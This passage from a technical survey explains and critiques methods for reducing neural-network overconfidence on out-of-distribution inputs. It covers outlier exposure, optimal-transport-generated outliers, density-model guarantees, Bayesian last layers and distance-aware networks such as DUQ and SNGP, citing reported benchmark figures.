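If confidence grows because a ReLU network is linear far from its data, training on noise should delay the growth without stopping it. Hein and colleagues checked this by scaling up random noise until confidence reached 99.9%. Training on noise with ACET raised the median scaling factor needed from 1.5 to $3 \times 10^{15}$ on MNIST, from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN and from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. When they brought the scaled CIFAR-100 images back into the valid pixel range, the share with confidence above 95% fell from 99.8% to zero. Training on noise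 had therefore changed the network's behaviour on images within that range, but confidence still grew outside it.

### Real images as outliers

Noise cannot teach a network which features of a photograph are irrelevant to its classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, therefore used a large, varied collection of real images or text. For a familiar example $x$ with label $y$ and an outlier $x'$, their loss is

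$$-\ln p_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(x').$$

With ten classes, the sum divided by $K$ adds 2.30 to the loss when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes for an outlier. It adds 8.19 when one class gets 99.9% and the others share the rest equally. A confident prediction on an outlier therefore raises the loss, whichever class the network predicts.

They fine-tuned trained classifiers with this loss for a few epochs. The training outliers for the CIFAR networks came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures. Those for the Tiny ImageNet and Places365 networks came from about 22,000 ImageNet categories; Places365 is a dataset of scenes. The researchers removed training images that overlapped with the test outliers. The table shows the AUROC from softmax confidence.

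| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of all test sets | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of all test sets | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Average of all test sets | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 72.8% | 97.9% |
| Places365 | Average of all test sets | 66.5% | 90.6% |
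| Places365 | Scenes of 69 other types | 61.5% | 63.1% |

The averages improved greatly, and the method also worked on text. A movie-review classifier improved from 61.6% to 89.3% after exposure to Wikipedia sentences. Detection improved even for unfamiliar inputs that did not resemble the outliers used in training. For example, a house-number classifier that had seen only natural pictures as outliers became better at detecting emojis.

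This supports Pearce and colleagues' description of a network as a filter, because training on outliers pushes the network to keep information that it would otherwise discard. But the method barely helped a CIFAR-100 network recognise CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar, or a scene classifier recognise new types of scene. The pickup trucks in CIFAR-100, for example, share most of their features with the trucks and cars in CIFAR-10. The large gain on other ImageNet classes suggests that similar classes can be separated if the outliers cover them, since the 22,000 categories probably included many that were similar to the test classes.

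Hendrycks and colleagues found that the choice of outliers matters in several ways:

- **Realism.** Training images with added noise did not work as outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern. Images from a generative network raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, whereas real images raised it to 97.2%.
- **Variety.** They exposed a CIFAR-10 network to some of the CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, another detection score. It was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50.
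- **Closeness.** For text, outliers that resembled the training data worked better, because obvious differences gave the network an easy cue. But putting more weight on the hardest outliers made it slightly worse at detecting noise.

Sheer quantity mattered less. Using only 50,000 of the web pictures made almost no difference to detection.

### Outliers built from the training data

A specialised task may have no suitable outlier collection. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, generate outliers from the training images instead. Their method starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each small image into a code of 256 numbers and can rebuild an image from a code.

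Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here it moves a uniform distribution onto the training codes, with each code receiving an equal share. This divides the space into cells, one for each training image, and the destination jumps from one code to another at the border between two cells. Tang and colleagues rank the borders by the angle between the two codes and keep the top 10%. For each outlier they blend the codes $y_i$ and $y_j$ on either side of a border,

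$$\hat{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j,$$

and rebuild an image from the blend. They then train the classifier to give that image a uniform prediction.

The procedure is close to mixup, but it blends codes instead of pixels and replaces the blended label with one that expresses complete uncertainty. Outliers from borders chosen by angle left confidence on unfamiliar images lower than outliers from random borders or from ordinary blending without borders.

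The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The last four columns give mean maximal confidence.

| Training | Test error | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.79% | 84.2% | 86.0% | 77.2% | 98.9% |
| CEDA | 8.55% | 71.6% | 80.2% | 60.7% | 43.0% |
| ACET | 6.87% | 82.2% | 82.4% | 65.2% | 10.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 6.80% | 55.8% | 80.9% | 68.6% | 91.2% |
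| Optimal transport | 7.52% | 13.2% | 64.8% | 30.4% | 26.4% |

Training with blends of familiar images lowered confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs by 21 points, compared with 4 to 6 points for noise. A blend contains familiar features in combinations that match no class, so this is some evidence that familiar features keep confidence high on the photographs.

The fall in confidence did not make those photographs easier to detect. Their AUROC dropped from 88.4% to 87.2%, while the AUROC for house numbers rose from 91.3% to 99.8%. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, average confidence on CIFAR-10 images instead rose from 56.3% to 61.9%.

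With this method, the error rate rose from 5.8% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10, from 23.0% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 23.9% to 26.4% on ImageNet, although Tang and colleagues say it does not sacrifice accuracy. The error may have risen because the method ignores class labels when choosing borders. It can therefore blend two images of the same class and train the network to be uncertain about a blend that may still look like that class.

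On ImageNet, confidence fell on all five sets of unfamiliar images, including a drop from 43.8% to 35.0% on one general collection. Confidence on familiar images rose from 79.7% to 88.9%, although accuracy was only 73.6%. That gap implies an expected calibration error of at least 0.15, but the paper reports 0.027, so the confidence and calibration figures cannot describe the same probabilities. Another table appears to contain a copying error, because for networks trained on house numbers, confidence on noise equals confidence on house numbers to two decimal places in six of nine columns.

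The comparison also casts doubt on one of ACET's earlier successes. Hein and colleagues' network dropped from 80.0% to 26.3% on house numbers, but the new network dropped only from 84.2% to 82.2%. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) started ACET's search from web pictures instead of blurred noise. ACET's AUROC on house numbers was then 93.7%, below the 95.8% of ordinary training. The original benefit may have depended on using blurred noise, since house numbers also contain broad, blurry patches of colour.

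### A density model with a guarantee

Training on outliers, real or artificial, cannot guarantee anything about inputs that are not among them. Meinke and Hein obtain a guarantee by combining the classifier with estimates of how likely an input is. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the estimated density of familiar images at $x$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ that of other images. If both kinds are equally common, the final probability of class $k$ is

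$$\hat{p}_k(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p_k(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the network's own softmax probability. With ten classes and a network confidence of 99.9%, the final confidence is 55% if the two densities are equal and 10.9% if the second is 100 times larger. The formula never changes which class ranks first.

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, and training keeps every Gaussian for other images at least twice as wide as the widest one for familiar images. Far from the data, the narrower density therefore shrinks faster. Because

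$$\hat{p}_k(x) \le \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + (K-1)\,\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}\right),$$

every probability approaches $1/K$, even if the network inside the formula is a ReLU network whose own confidence approaches 1. This gives neural networks the kind of guarantee that radial basis function networks already had.

A simplified case shows how abruptly the correction can take effect. Suppose each density is a single Gaussian with the same centre, of widths 1 and 2, in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. At distance $r$ from the centre, the logarithm of $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ is

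$$3072 \ln 2 - 0.375\,r^2.$$

A typical familiar image lies about 55 units out. At $r = 75$ the logarithm is still $+20$, so the network's own confidence is unchanged. At $r = 76$ it is $-37$, and every class gets almost exactly 10%. In high dimensions, the density model makes this transition over a very short distance.

The formula also limits confidence throughout a ball around a given input. Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise and found, for each, the largest ball in which their model provably stays below 11% confidence (1.1% with 100 classes). They searched those balls for images on which other methods were more confident than on the median familiar image. On CIFAR-10, the search succeeded for all 200 images against ordinary training, an ensemble of five networks and outlier exposure. Against ACET, it never succeeded on CIFAR-10 but did in 3.5% of cases on CIFAR-100. The test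 favours Meinke and Hein's model, because its guarantee determined where to search, but it shows that a network trained with outlier exposure can detect ordinary noise and still be confident on images very close to it.

The densities add little for natural photographs. For CIFAR-10 networks shown CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC was 87.3% with ordinary training, 95.3% with outlier exposure and 94.2% with the density model. Outlier exposure and the density model used the same web pictures as outliers, which probably explains most of their gain over ordinary training. If the density model classifies a photograph of an unseen class as familiar, it leaves the network's confidence unchanged.

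Tang and colleagues' comparison supports this. The density model trained with web pictures had a confidence of 10.0% on adversarial noise but 81.5% on CIFAR-100 photographs and 98.0% on adversarial examples. A version that used only noise as outliers lowered confidence on the CIFAR-100 photographs to 76.0%. But that version had an error rate of 50.7% when trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.0% for ordinary training.

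### Uncertain weights in the last layer

Another approach takes less compute. It leaves the trained network unchanged and adds uncertainty about the last layer's weights. A Bayesian last layer has a distribution over the weight values that fit the data, instead of one value for each weight, and averages its predictions over that distribution. When the data don't determine a weight well, predictions that depend on it are less confident.

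Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse the two-class case. Let $\phi$ be the features entering the last layer, and let the weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A standard approximation replaces the logit gap $\mu \cdot \phi$ with

$$z = \frac{\mu \cdot \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}.$$

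The sign of $z$ is the sign of $\mu \cdot \phi$, so the decision boundary and the accuracy stay the same. If the features grow by a factor $\alpha$, the numerator grows by $\alpha$ and so, eventually, does the denominator. The gap levels off, and Theorem 2.4 shows that as an input is scaled up without limit, the confidence tends to at most

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-B}}, \qquad B = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}},$$

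where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction that the data determine best.

This stops confidence from growing towards 100%, which supports Kristiadi and colleagues' view that the growth comes from ignoring uncertainty about the weights. But the limit can still be high, such as 96.1% when $\|\mu\| = 2$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 1$. More training data usually makes the weights more certain, which lowers $\lambda_{\min}$, and at $\lambda_{\min} = 0.1$ the limit is 99.996%.

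In a network without offsets, scaling up an input still raises its confidence until it levels off. For example, a familiar input whose gap has a mean of 5 and a variance of 2 gets a confidence of 97.7%, compared with 99.3% if the weights were fixed. Multiplying that input by 100 raises the confidence to 99.6%. Confidence is low far from the data only if the features point in a direction where the weights are very uncertain.

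The usual way to obtain $\Sigma$ is a Laplace approximation, which needs no retraining. It measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights and combines this with an assumed prior variance. A larger prior variance lowers confidence far from the data, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that it also makes the network underconfident on familiar inputs. Their proofs cover only two classes, but they report that the approach also works in experiments with more.

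### Distance-aware networks and feature collapse

A last layer receives only the features, so it must give the same confidence to any two inputs with the same features. Researchers call it feature collapse when a network maps an unfamiliar input onto the features of a training class. For example, Pearce and colleagues' network placed handwritten digits among ankle boots.

Suppose the training examples of two classes lie at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The feature map $h(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ is enough to classify them perfectly. But it also maps the distant point $(1, 50)$ to the same feature value as the first class, so a detector that measures distance between features would treat it as familiar.

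The opposite fault is too much sensitivity. With $h(x_1, x_2) = (x_1, 100x_2)$, a familiar input with an error of only 0.05 in its second value lands 5 units from its class. The network would then be uncertain about ordinary test examples. A distance-aware network therefore needs both a lower and an upper bound on its sensitivity:

$$L_1\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\|x-x'\|.$$

The lower bound keeps distant inputs from collapsing onto familiar features, and the upper bound keeps familiar inputs close to their class.

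Van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2020 method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces the softmax with a score for each class that falls as the features get farther from that class's centre. The scores need not sum to one, so all of them can be close to zero. To discourage collapse, training penalises the slope of the summed scores with respect to the input when it is above or below a target value. This penalty applies only at the training examples, and the slope of a single sum describes sensitivity in only one direction at each example, so the features can still collapse in other directions.

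The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues proposed in the same year, builds the bounds into residual layers of the form $x + g(x)$. If the Lipschitz constant of $g$ is at most $c$, with $c$ below 1, then each layer changes the distance between two inputs by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. Over $L$ layers, the factor lies between

$$(1-c)^L \quad\text{and}\quad (1+c)^L.$$

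A last layer that approximates a Gaussian process becomes less confident as an input's features move away from those of the training data. In Grefsrud and colleagues' two-dimensional tests, an ordinary Gaussian process gave about 50% confidence far from the data, as intended. SNGP should behave similarly if its features preserve distance.

Preserving distance limits what the layers can learn. With ten layers and $c = 0.1$, distances change by a factor between 0.35 and 2.6, so the network can do little to bring varied images of one class together. With $c = 0.9$, the factor can be anywhere from $10^{-10}$ to 613, which in practice allows distant inputs to collapse together. The bounds also fail wherever a network reduces the number of dimensions. A ResNet-18 turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features, and no continuous map to fewer dimensions can keep all distant inputs apart.

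These limits may help explain why spectral normalisation alone had no consistent benefit in Pinto and colleagues' tests.

Even a network that satisfied both bounds would preserve distances between pixel values, which need not reflect what an image shows. In pixel values, a photograph of a duck on a lake can be closer to a photograph of the same lake without the duck than to another photograph of a duck. The network would then place the photograph of the empty lake near photographs of waterbirds.
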